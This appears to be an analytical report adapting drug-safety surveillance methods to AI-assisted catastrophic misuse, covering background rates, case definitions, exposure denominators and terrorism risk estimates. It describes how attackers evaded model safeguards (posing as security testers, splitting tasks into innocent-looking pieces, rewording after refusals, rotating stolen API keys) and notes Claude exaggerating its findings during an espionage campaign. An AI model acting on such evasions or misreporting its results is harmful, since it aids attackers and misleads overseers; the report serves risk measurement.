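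A simpler technique is to watch for a sudden rise in reports on a single product. The European Medicines Agency suggests this for problems that change over time, such as a developing culture of drug abuse. That example seems close to AI misuse. The agency also warns that reports can rise because more people are using the product or because of unfounded publicity, and that few studies have tested whether the technique works. AI use has grown so quickly that incidents would probably rise even if each user were no more likely to cause harm.

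### Harms distinctive enough to stand out

Thalidomide is the best-known case of doctors recognizing a drug's harm from a small number of patients. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked it to severe birth defects, including shortened or missing limbs. These limb defects were so rare that a cluster of them needed an explanation.

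McBride did refer to a background rate. In a short letter to *The Lancet*, he wrote that almost 20% of babies born to women who had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities, while about 1.5% of all babies had congenital abnormalities. The gap was so wide that an error of a few percentage points in either figure would not have mattered. But a single affected baby would have been weak evidence against the drug, since the same limb defects occasionally occur without it.

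The clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine also stood out partly because some patients had a clot in the brain's veins (CVST) together with a very low platelet count, a combination doctors rarely saw. It resembled a known immune reaction to heparin, a blood thinner, which suggested a mechanism. The European Medicines Agency still checked the cases against the background rate of CVST.

Later studies show that such a rare harm is hard to measure even with enormous data sets. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* (Li, Burn and colleagues, 2022) compared over 760,000 people who had received the Janssen vaccine, which uses a similar technology to AstraZeneca's, with about 2.9 million who had received Pfizer's. The combination of venous clots and low platelets was 2.26 times as frequent after Janssen, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 5.52,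 so the study could not rule out equal risk, and waiting for a clear statistical result would have taken far too long.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of designated medical events, which its *Signal management* describes as inherently serious and often related to medicines. Reviewers pay special attention to reports of these conditions whether or not the reports pass a statistical threshold. The list has 62 conditions, including liver failure, blindness and anaphylactic shock, according to RAPS's *EMA releases list of medical events*. It leaves out conditions that are common in the general population because a single report of one would mean little.

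A similar list for AI would be easy to write. It might include any release of a dangerous pathogen, or any long power grid failure, in which the attacker had used AI. The EMA could draw on decades of cases to decide which conditions are often related to medicines, but there is no comparable history of AI-assisted catastrophes, so the AI list would depend on experts' judgment about what AI might do.

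Regulators also don't necessarily act on a single report of a condition on the EMA's list. Among signals that regulators and researchers announced between 1986 and 2020, the median number of supporting reports was 15 for conditions now on the list and 20 for others. Many of these signals predate the list.

A single report can sometimes be enough to establish the cause. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of case in which a well-documented report can do this without further studies:

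- The drug itself forms the damage. Some patients who take triamterene, a pill that increases urination, develop kidney stones made almost entirely of the drug.
- The location or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when someone holds an aspirin against a sore tooth and develops an ulcer there.
- A laboratory or skin test can reproduce the effect. Doctors can apply a drug to two patches of a patient's skin and expose only one to light, to confirm an allergy that depends on both.
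- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one found in the product or in a contaminated batch.

None of these requires knowing how often kidney stones or mouth ulcers occur, because the evidence connects the drug to the damage in the individual patient. Aronson and Hauben compare finding the drug in a kidney stone to catching a suspect red-handed, but warn that the drug may be a bystander. A stone that contains only a little triamterene may have formed for another reason and picked up the drug later. They also point out that even definitive cases cannot show how large the risk is, which takes studies with independent data.

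Case reports of all kinds have strongly influenced regulators. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, they formed part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. They were the main source of evidence for 85% of withdrawals in the 1950s, but only 35% after 2000.

### The argument from a single case

These examples suggest that the missing background rate may not matter for catastrophic misuse. The argument has three premises:

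1. The background rate of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks is close to zero.
2. When the background rate is close to zero, a single case is far more than we would expect.
3. Investigators could document one such attack well enough to be confident that AI assisted it.

It follows that one well-documented attack would be a safety signal, even if nobody could put an exact figure on the background rate.

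The first premise is trivially true if it means that no AI-assisted attacks would happen in a world without AI. In the same sense, the background rate of "clots after vaccination" among unvaccinated people is zero, but that is not evidence about whether vaccines cause clots. The relevant background rate is how often someone who happened to use AI would have carried out the same attack anyway. That rate will not stay near zero if chatbots become as ordinary as search engines.

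Suppose that without AI the world would see one attack above some threshold of deaths every ten years, and that half of all attackers now use a chatbot for something, even if only to translate a document. We should then expect an attack by a chatbot user about once every twenty years even if chatbots don't help attackers. If every attacker used a chatbot, we should expect such an attack about once every ten years.

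With these invented numbers, the second premise fails. Over four years, roughly the time since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the expected number of coincidental cases would be 0.2, and the chance of seeing at least one would be about 18%. The German regulator's rule requires the lower end of the 95% interval for the ratio to be above 1, so a single case counts as a signal only if the expected number over those four years is below about 0.025, or less than one coincidental case every 160 years.

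For some kinds of attack, the rate may be as low as one in 160 years. No one is known to have killed thousands of people with an engineered pathogen, but people have been able to engineer pathogens for only about half a century, which is far too short to demonstrate a rate that low. Watching for many kinds of attack also makes a coincidence more likely. With ten kinds, each with an expected number of 0.025, the chance that at least one happens by coincidence is about 22%.

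So the argument does need some information about the background rate, although an upper limit would be enough, as it was for CVST.

The argument can avoid this difficulty by relying more on the third premise. If investigators count only attacks that could not have succeeded without AI, they exclude most coincidences, and the first premise becomes much more plausible. The same reasoning applies to the kidney stone made of triamterene. An attack would be comparable if it followed detailed instructions from a chatbot that the attacker could not have obtained or worked out another way. If the attacker had used the chatbot only to summarize published articles, the case would be more like the trace of triamterene in an ordinary stone.

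Investigators may be unable to tell these cases apart. A patient has no reason to hide a kidney stone from the laboratory, but an attacker may delete the conversation, and a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with the developer. Police and intelligence agencies may also keep the evidence secret for years, so public databases would lack a well-documented case even if one existed.

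I think the argument succeeds in a narrower form.

Strong evidence that even one attack depended on AI would be a safety signal, because a signal only has to justify an investigation. How much it should change estimates of future risk is a separate problem.

### The cost of the first case

The main objection is that preventing catastrophes cannot wait for lessons from the first cases, as drug safety does. Medicines go on sale before anyone knows all their rare or delayed effects, because clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal them. Regulators accept that some patients will be harmed before a pattern emerges. Each of the first CVST cases was a tragedy for one family, but together they gave doctors and governments a warning while most of the vaccination campaign was still ahead.

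With catastrophic misuse, the first report could arrive after thousands of deaths. Thalidomide, remembered as a disastrous failure of drug safety, harmed more than 10,000 children over about four years, by the usual estimates. A successful release of a contagious pathogen could do as much damage in a single event. Even a system that immediately recognized the attack as AI-assisted would not have prevented it.

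Acting on the signal could also be harder for AI misuse. Thalidomide's manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany within weeks of Lenz's warning, and each pharmacy that stopped selling it reduced the harm. An AI company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

Despite this objection, a first case would still have some value as evidence. If other people could repeat the attack, recognizing AI's part in it might prevent the next one. The first attack might also be much smaller than the worst possible one, for example if a pathogen fails to spread or a grid operator restores power within hours. A single well-documented event could then reveal the danger from AI, as the first dozen cases of CVST did for the vaccine. But the first attack could also be a large one.

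## What counts as a case and as exposure when harm is deliberate

A first case is only useful as evidence if people agree that it is one. For a medicine, much of the work goes into defining the illness, such as deciding which scans show a clot. Exposure is simpler to define, because a patient either had the vaccine in the past 28 days or didn't. With AI misuse, the harm is often easier to define than the exposure. People can recognize a citywide blackout without a written definition, but they can disagree about what the attacker must have done with AI for it to count.

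### Three case definitions

Someone compiling a list of AI-related attacks could include an attack if:

- the attacker used AI at any stage (the use definition)
- AI made the attack easier, faster, larger or more likely to succeed (the help definition)
- the harm would not have happened without AI (the necessity definition)

Every attack that meets the necessity definition also meets the other two, so a stricter definition can only lower the count.

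The use definition is the easiest to apply, but it becomes less informative as AI use becomes ordinary. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) adopt it for cyberattacks on large financial firms and assume that practically all sophisticated attacks on the industry now involve some AI. If they are right, a count of AI-enabled attacks is effectively a count of sophisticated attacks, and it could double for reasons unrelated to AI.

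Public databases don't agree on a definition either. According to Agarwal and Nene, the AIAAIC repository defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", and it sets no condition on what the AI contributed. An earlier OECD definition covered only events in which the development or use of AI had caused harm or infringed human rights. The AIID uses the looser-sounding word "implicated", but its editors come close to the necessity definition by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred anyway.

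Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Their paper is about harms "caused by" general-purpose AI, yet its examples include explosives attacks that AI "assisted in planning". Those attacks meet the help definition but might well have happened without AI.

### A fraud email

Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, and the recipient sends him money. This meets the use definition. It probably also meets the help definition, even if the chatbot only corrected his grammar. It almost certainly fails the necessity definition, because scammers wrote such emails long before chatbots existed.

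That last judgment can be reasonable for each email and still be wrong for all of them together. Suppose scammers send a million emails they wrote themselves, and 1,000 people pay. They send another million, written by a chatbot, to similar people, and 1,400 pay. The chatbot accounts for about 400 extra victims, but nobody can say which 400. A compiler who applied the use definition would count 1,400 cases, while one who applied the necessity definition to each victim in turn might count none.

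Epidemiologists face the same problem with smoking and lung cancer. They can estimate how many cases smoking causes without being able to identify the patients who would otherwise have stayed healthy. But that estimate requires data on large numbers of smokers and nonsmokers, and there is no similarly large set of catastrophic attacks to study.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

A harder example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The espionage was far below any threshold for catastrophic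 misuse, but few attacks involving AI are publicly documented in such detail.

A human operator entered a target. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then scanned the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. The operator reviewed the results and approved the break-in. Afterwards Claude collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data, and the operator decided what to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

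The campaign clearly meets the use definition, and there is good evidence that it also meets the help definition. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. But he also said that people had done the hardest part, which was building the software framework that directed Claude. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

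Outsiders questioned how much difference the AI had made. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Anthropic itself reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools. The AIID's entry on the campaign includes Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

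Even if the figure of 80 to 90% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much the AI helped. AI could do 90% of the work and add little if ordinary scanning software could have done most of the same steps. In another attack, a model might decide the outcome with one correct piece of advice that took a few seconds to produce. What matters here is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI system over what other available tools allow. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the word for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and tries to judge this by the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

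Whether the campaign meets the necessity definition depends partly on whether we count the whole campaign or each attempted attack. A state could presumably have found ten hackers to run the campaign without AI. If the group could spare only two people, it might have attacked 6 organizations without AI instead of 30. AI would then have been necessary for 24 of the attempts but not for the campaign.

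The AIID counts the whole campaign as one incident. Anthropic's report would support counting about 30 attempts or a handful of intrusions. CyberScoop reported in its opening sentence that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, so anyone who relied on that article would record several times too many successful attacks.

The answer also depends on what the group would have used instead. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to choose Claude when they had their own private models. If they would otherwise have used one of those, Claude wasn't necessary to the campaign, though AI may have been. Someone who applied the necessity definition to each model separately could conclude that neither was necessary, since either could have replaced the other. A necessity definition therefore has to specify whether the alternative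 is a world without AI or without one particular product.

### An attacker who could have used a search engine

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot how his region's electrical substations are connected. He uses the answer to cause a blackout, and several hospital patients die. He could have found the same information on the first page of search results.

The attack meets the use definition, and the help definition if saving him some reading counts as help. To apply the necessity definition, we need to know whether he would have used a search engine instead, not just whether he could have. If he had been collecting maps for two years, he almost certainly would have. But if he was acting on impulse and would have lost interest after half an hour of reading, the attack meets the definition even though the information was public. His conversation with the chatbot might be identical in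 both cases.

The necessity definition best excludes coincidences, but it requires a judgment about events that never happened. The help definition is more practical if compilers record how strong the evidence is, much as drug safety assessors grade the link between a drug and an illness as certain, probable or possible. An entry on an attack could list what the AI supplied, what the attacker already knew and which alternatives were available, so that other people could apply their own definition to the same facts.

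### What a company's logs can prove

A doctor who suspects a drug reaction often has to rely on what the patient remembers about doses and dates. An AI company that keeps logs can have the full text and time of each request and answer, which can establish exposure far more precisely than a patient history.

The logs of the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, show that Claude was handling several operations per second at the campaign's peak, much too fast for a person typing questions. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analyzing stolen information and not explaining things to a human reader. Anthropic could also see that the operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. According to CyberScoop, the logs contained circumstantial evidence of who the operators were. The group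 mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

A company can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see whether the group also used other models. In its 2026 report, Anthropic says it cannot see what happens to influence operations, such as networks of fake news sites, once they go live, so it relies on outside research to find out. A log can show that a model gave dangerous instructions without showing that anyone followed them or that they worked.

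The account may also belong to someone other than the attacker. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that let software use an AI model at a customer's expense. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group, stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. In the logs, those attacks would have appeared under a legitimate customer's account.

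Investigators also cannot tell from logs what the attacker would have done without the model. Doctors can sometimes answer the equivalent question about a drug by stopping it to see whether the symptoms fade, and occasionally by starting it again, but nobody can rerun an attack without the model.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the logs, so they have to trust the company's summary. Beaumont complained that Anthropic's 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with companies and research labs.

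Using an openly released model doesn't leave even this record. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Investigators would then have to look for traces on the attacker's own computer.

This skews any list of known cases towards companies that monitor their users and publish what they find. Saade noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have far more resources for detecting attackers than are available for open-source models. A model may have more documented cases because its owner monitors its use more closely. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so their proportions can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

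### Santoro's denominator problem

Even an agreed list of cases would provide only the numerator of a rate. In April 2026, Michael Santoro called the lack of exposure data the "denominator problem" in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026). Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, was advising a project that involved the AIID and two research groups. He argues that reported AI harms could double just because use had doubled or because reporting or detection had improved, much as reports on the migraine pill rose while its rate fell.

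He contrasts most AI with driverless cars, for which regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues did this calculation and found 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

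Mengesha and colleagues had no complete mileage figure for 2025, so the mileage is somewhat less accessible than Santoro suggests. They estimated it from mileage milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had posted on social media and from two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these shares would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds even though the mileage estimate is fairly rough.

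There is no obvious equivalent of a mile for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Santoro suggests that the denominator could be the number of files people generate, of people who see them, or of situations in which they could do harm, but no registry records any of these. He also cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

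For hospitals, he distinguishes three possible denominators: outputs from an AI system, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and patient encounters in which AI is active. One hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same harms would give a much lower rate per output than per encounter. He adds that a reliable rate of harm per AI-assisted decision wouldn't show that AI caused the harm, because showing causation requires a comparison with care given without AI.

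### Five denominators for one set of attacks

To calculate a rate for deliberate attacks, we could divide the number of cases by the number of queries, users, malicious users, attempted attacks or potential targets. In the invented example below, criminals who use AI shut down the computer systems of 20 hospitals in one year and 40 in the next.

| Denominator | First year | Hospitals shut down | Second year | Hospitals shut down | Change in rate |
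|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 500 billion | 1 per 25 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1 per 37.5 billion | Down by a third |
| Users | 500 million | 1 per 25 million | 1 billion | 1 per 25 million | None |
| Malicious users | 50,000 | 1 per 2,500 | 50,000 | 1 per 1,250 | Doubled |
| Attempted attacks | 4,000 | 1 per 200 | 16,000 | 1 per 400 | Halved |
| Potential targets (hospitals) | 10,000 | 1 per 500 | 10,000 | 1 per 250 | Doubled |

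In the first year, the rate per attempted attack is 125 million times the rate per query. Both rates can be correct because they measure different things. A bigger problem is that the direction of the trend depends on which rate is used. An AI company could truthfully report that attacks per query had fallen by a third while a hospital association correctly reported that its members' risk had doubled.

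AI companies can count the queries on their own services, but nobody can count them for downloaded models. The rate per query is the chance that a typical request forms part of a successful attack. It falls when more students use chatbots for homework, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Agents distort it further because they send so many requests. If two gangs each shut down one hospital, but one gang's agents send a thousand times as many requests, that gang's rate per query is a thousand times lower.

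Companies can estimate the number of **users** from accounts, although one person may have several accounts and several criminals may share one. Dividing the number of such attacks by the number of users gives the chance that a typical user carries one out. Like the rate per query, this figure depends heavily on how many harmless people sign up.

**Malicious users** are a more relevant group, because the rate is supposed to show how often someone who intends harm succeeds, but companies know only about those they catch. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and the number it missed is unknown. If a company gets better at spotting malicious users after they have done harm, its denominator grows and the rate falls, even though no harm has been prevented.

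Hospitals, police forces and insurers each see some of the **attempted attacks**, though Mengesha and colleagues write that "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". The rate per attempt measures how often attacks succeed, which is useful to people who design defenses. But it can hide the effect of AI, because AI may also encourage more people to try. In the table, the success rate halves while the number of hospitals shut down doubles.

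**Potential targets** are the easiest to count because lists of hospitals exist. For financial firms with at least 1,000 employees, Mengesha and colleagues combined several sources to estimate that there are 1,500 to 2,500 worldwide. The resulting rate is the yearly risk to an average target, which an insurer would want to know. But the number of banks or hospitals barely changes from year to year, so the rate rises and falls with the raw count of cases. Mengesha and colleagues would prefer to know how many targets attackers actually went after, but they found no usable figure and left the trend for financial firms unclassified.

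Comparing attacks with a background rate also requires the same kind of exposure for the observed and expected numbers. Person-years work for vaccines because unvaccinated people also accumulate them. AI queries, AI users and malicious AI users cannot serve as the denominator for a background rate, because a world without AI has none of them. The rate could instead be calculated per attempted attack or per potential target, since both existed before AI.

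For catastrophic misuse, potential targets are probably the better denominator. Nearly everyone is a potential victim of a contagious pathogen, so the denominator is the whole population over a period of time, and the rate is a number of attacks per year. This rate doesn't isolate the effect of AI, but it at least includes attacks by people who wouldn't have tried without AI.

### How attackers change the rate

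Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes risk builds up passively as people use AI, and that deliberate harm breaks this assumption. Like a poisoner, an attacker can respond to being watched, and he also chooses which tool to use.

Counting only malicious users as exposed makes it hard to compare models. If skilled hackers prefer one model, it may have more successful attacks per malicious user than its competitors, even if all the models are equally helpful, because the rate also depends on the users' skill.

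Attackers also disguise their activity. The GTG-1002 operators split their campaign into small tasks that each looked innocent, so a count of suspicious requests could have missed most of it. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties and media outlets in 2026. He rotated among stolen API keys so that his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Data like these count some malicious use as legitimate, as if a hospital had recorded some of its vaccinated patients as unvaccinated.

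When a company blocks an attacker, he may change the request or go elsewhere. In an influence operation in the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator had it attribute the claims to anonymous sources instead. Another criminal group stole API keys for several companies' models, which would make it easy to switch models.

Suppose 100 attackers use model A and 10 succeed, while none use model B. Model A's developer then blocks 80 of them, and they all move to B with the same chance of success. Successful attacks fall from 10 to 2 with A and rise from 0 to 8 with B, although B's developer has changed nothing, and the total is still 10. In practice some of the 80 would probably give up, but A's figures alone would not show how many.

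Attackers learn from each other as well. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the method it documented in the GTG-1002 campaign among every class of attacker it investigated, from government spies to individuals. Some groups may have developed it independently, but others used publicly available software such as PentAGI, which provides much of the same tooling. If one successful attack makes the next more likely, a low past rate is weak evidence that the rate will stay low.

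Copying also makes the usual statistics unreliable. The Poisson intervals used for vaccine reports assume that cases occur independently, which is reasonable for blood clots in different patients. But one Russian-speaking group found a method that worked and tried it on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Counting these as thirty independent attacks gives a 95% Poisson interval of about 20 to 43, while counting them as one campaign gives an interval of about 0.025 to 5.6, whose upper end is more than 200 times the lower. The second interval is a better guide to how often such campaigns occur.

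Defenders and attackers both change how often attacks succeed. Anthropic says it used each case to improve its safeguards. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security software could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. A success rate measured before either side made such a change may be out of date a week later.

The rate of attacks per user or per query is not a stable property of an AI model. A laboratory can repeatedly test how one version of a model answers a dangerous request, much as it can test a drug on cells, but how often the answer leads to harm depends on who asks, what other resources they have and how well their targets are defended.

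### Whether drugs have the same problem

A pharmacovigilance specialist could fairly object that people misuse drugs too, and that rates of drug harms also change. In 2010 the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin introduced tablets that were harder to crush and inject. Abuse of OxyContin fell, but some users switched to heroin. This closely resembles blocked attackers moving from model A to model B.

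Patients don't take drugs at random either. Doctors may save a new medicine for people who haven't improved on older ones, which can make it look dangerous because its users were sicker to begin with. How people use a medicine can also change quickly, as when a diabetes drug becomes popular for weight loss. Drug safety monitors still find harms, even though they have never had a perfectly stable background rate.

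Pharmacies and insurers keep records of who received most medicines. When doctors start prescribing a drug to sicker patients, these records often help analysts see the change and compare those patients with others who are equally ill. Exposure data are much worse for illegal drug use. AI misuse is similar, because the people whose use matters most try to keep it out of the records.

Patients and doctors can change who takes a drug and how much, but because of biology, the same dose tends to have similar effects in similar people. A new group of patients also doesn't look for ways to make the side effects worse, whereas an attacker tries to increase the harm.

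Rates can still be useful when harm is deliberate. Fraudsters constantly change their methods, but banks can measure card fraud as a share of spending because there are enough cases to recalculate the rate every few months. Even an estimate that is valid for only six months can help a bank decide what to fix. The same approach could work for common forms of AI misuse, such as voice-cloning scams, if someone collected the data.

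The reply fails for catastrophic misuse because attacks are too rare to keep the rate up to date. If they are decades apart, the models, attackers and defenses will all have changed before the second one happens.

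## Estimating how often catastrophic attacks would happen without AI

The equivalent of a background rate for deliberate attacks is how often attacks of a given size would happen without AI assistance. Analysts who studied blood clots after vaccination could use health records from before the vaccines existed, or from people who had not recently had a dose. Records from before AI assistance contain almost no catastrophic attacks, and people unaffected by AI are getting harder to find.

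### Why nobody can look the rate up

Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the anthrax letters of 2001, according to a review cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic.

Attempts are more common, but their number depends heavily on the case definition. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, uses a database that lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 130 of which involved biological agents. Elsewhere in his analysis, he takes from the same database only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents, presumably because he applied a narrower definition.

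Some plots never become public. American police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they stop locally, and may prefer not to disclose them. Public sources show about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was above 10 a year, more than 30 times as high.

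Even a complete record would describe attackers who had the tools of their time. Laboratory methods have become simpler since the 1980s and 1990s, when many of the best-known failures took place, so the rate in a 2026 without AI might be higher than in 1990. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT would wrongly attribute any such increase to AI. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

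The remaining option is to compare AI users with nonusers over the same period, as vaccine studies do. But once AI is in general use, nonusers are unusual, and their attack rate may differ from the rate in a world without AI. Attackers who avoid chatbots may do so because they are careful about leaving records, and careful attackers may be more likely to succeed. AI can also affect people who never use it, for example if it helps the police find them.

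Experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected add that biology is hard to measure because data are uncertain, results vary between settings, and much laboratory skill is never written down. These problems make it harder to set a credible baseline.

Researchers have instead extrapolated from smaller attacks, multiplied estimates for each step an attacker would have to complete, or asked experts for a number.

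### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Small attacks are common enough to count, and their sizes follow a fairly regular pattern. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this pattern to estimate the chance of an attack as large as the one on New York on September 11, 2001. Their data covered 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people in their data, and based the estimate on the remaining attacks, the largest of which had killed about 500.

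They concentrated on attacks with at least 10 deaths, about 8% of the total. In this upper part, or tail, the sizes fit a power law:

share of these attacks that kill at least x people = (x / 10)^−1.4

Each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about 25 times rarer, so only about 1 in 2,600 attacks in the tail should reach 2,749 deaths. With about 1,100 attacks in the tail, the list should contain 0.42 attacks of that size on average, which means a 34% chance of at least one. Clauset and Woodard's fuller calculation gives 30%. They repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamplings of the data, because a few large attacks can noticeably change the slope.

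However, two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, also fit the data. Both eventually fall off faster than a power law, and statistical tests could not show that any of the three fitted better than the others.

| Tail model | Chance that one deadly attack kills at least 2,749 | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starts at 10 deaths | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
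| Power law, start of tail estimated | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6–17% |

The estimate varies threefold depending on the choice of curve. That variation is acceptable for judging whether an attack like 9/11 was extremely unlikely, because all four estimates are well above zero.

The estimates differ more as we extend the curves further beyond the data. Suppose there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year, close to what Clauset and Woodard call the status quo. If we extend the first power law to 100,000 deaths, we should expect an attack that large about once every 2,800 years. International attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, have a flatter slope of 0.93 instead of 1.4. If that slope applied beyond the size of 9/11, the interval would fall to about 500 years. The other two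 curves would make it longer than 2,800 years. No attack in the data is large enough to show which is right.

We can also learn little about epidemics from this curve, because it was fitted mostly to attacks that used explosives, guns or fire. No car bomb can kill 100,000 people, but a contagious pathogen can because it spreads on its own. Clauset and Woodard did find that unconventional weapons have a heavier tail, but chemical and biological attacks were so rare at every size that they contributed little to the estimate.

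The method also assumes that the future resembles the past. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share with at least 10 deaths stayed about the same. For 2012 to 2021, the power law gave a 12% chance of another attack the size of 9/11 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% if there were 2,000 and 94% if there were 10,000. The log-normal gave 4%, 19% and 64% for the same rates.

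In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), other statisticians objected to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard replied in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) that the sizes of attacks are remarkably regular given how much each one depends on circumstances, so small attacks may be a sound guide to large ones. I find this argument convincing for attacks a few times larger than those already seen, but much weaker for a weapon that works differently and has hardly ever been used.

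### Multiplying the steps in Righetti's model

Righetti breaks the problem into steps and estimates each one. His model covers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, not directed by a state or a terrorist organization, deliberately starts an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The model excludes anthrax and other agents that don't spread from person to person.

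The calculation is a chain of multiplications:

chance of an epidemic per year = number of people × laboratory success rate × operational success rate × attempts per person per year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic

Righetti does this separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table multiplies his central values for a world without the additional AI capabilities.

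| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to do both | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Attempts per million such people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

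Together the groups have a 0.81% chance of an attack per year. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.16% a year, or about one every 600 years. His published figure is 0.15%, with a range of 0.02% to 1.4%. It differs slightly from 0.16% because he ran simulations that drew each input from a range of values.

**The number of people** is the best-supported estimate. Righetti starts with US degree statistics, subtracts people who couldn't afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the whole world. His range for biology PhDs is 40,000 to 400,000, which is wide for a head count but narrow compared with the estimates that follow.

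**Laboratory success** is much less certain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought that most novices could manage. An earlier study estimated a 55–75% success rate for highly skilled people, but the survey he drew on implied about 11% for biology PhDs. As a rough check, he borrowed an error rate from surgery. If a procedure has 14 difficult steps and each goes wrong 3% of the time, 65% of attempts succeed. He settled on 20%, with a range of 5% to 50%.

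Success also depends on persistence. Righetti estimates that only about a third of people who spend a month on such a project would continue for three months, and 4% for two years. STEM graduates would mostly need at least a year, so their success rate is low partly because many give up.

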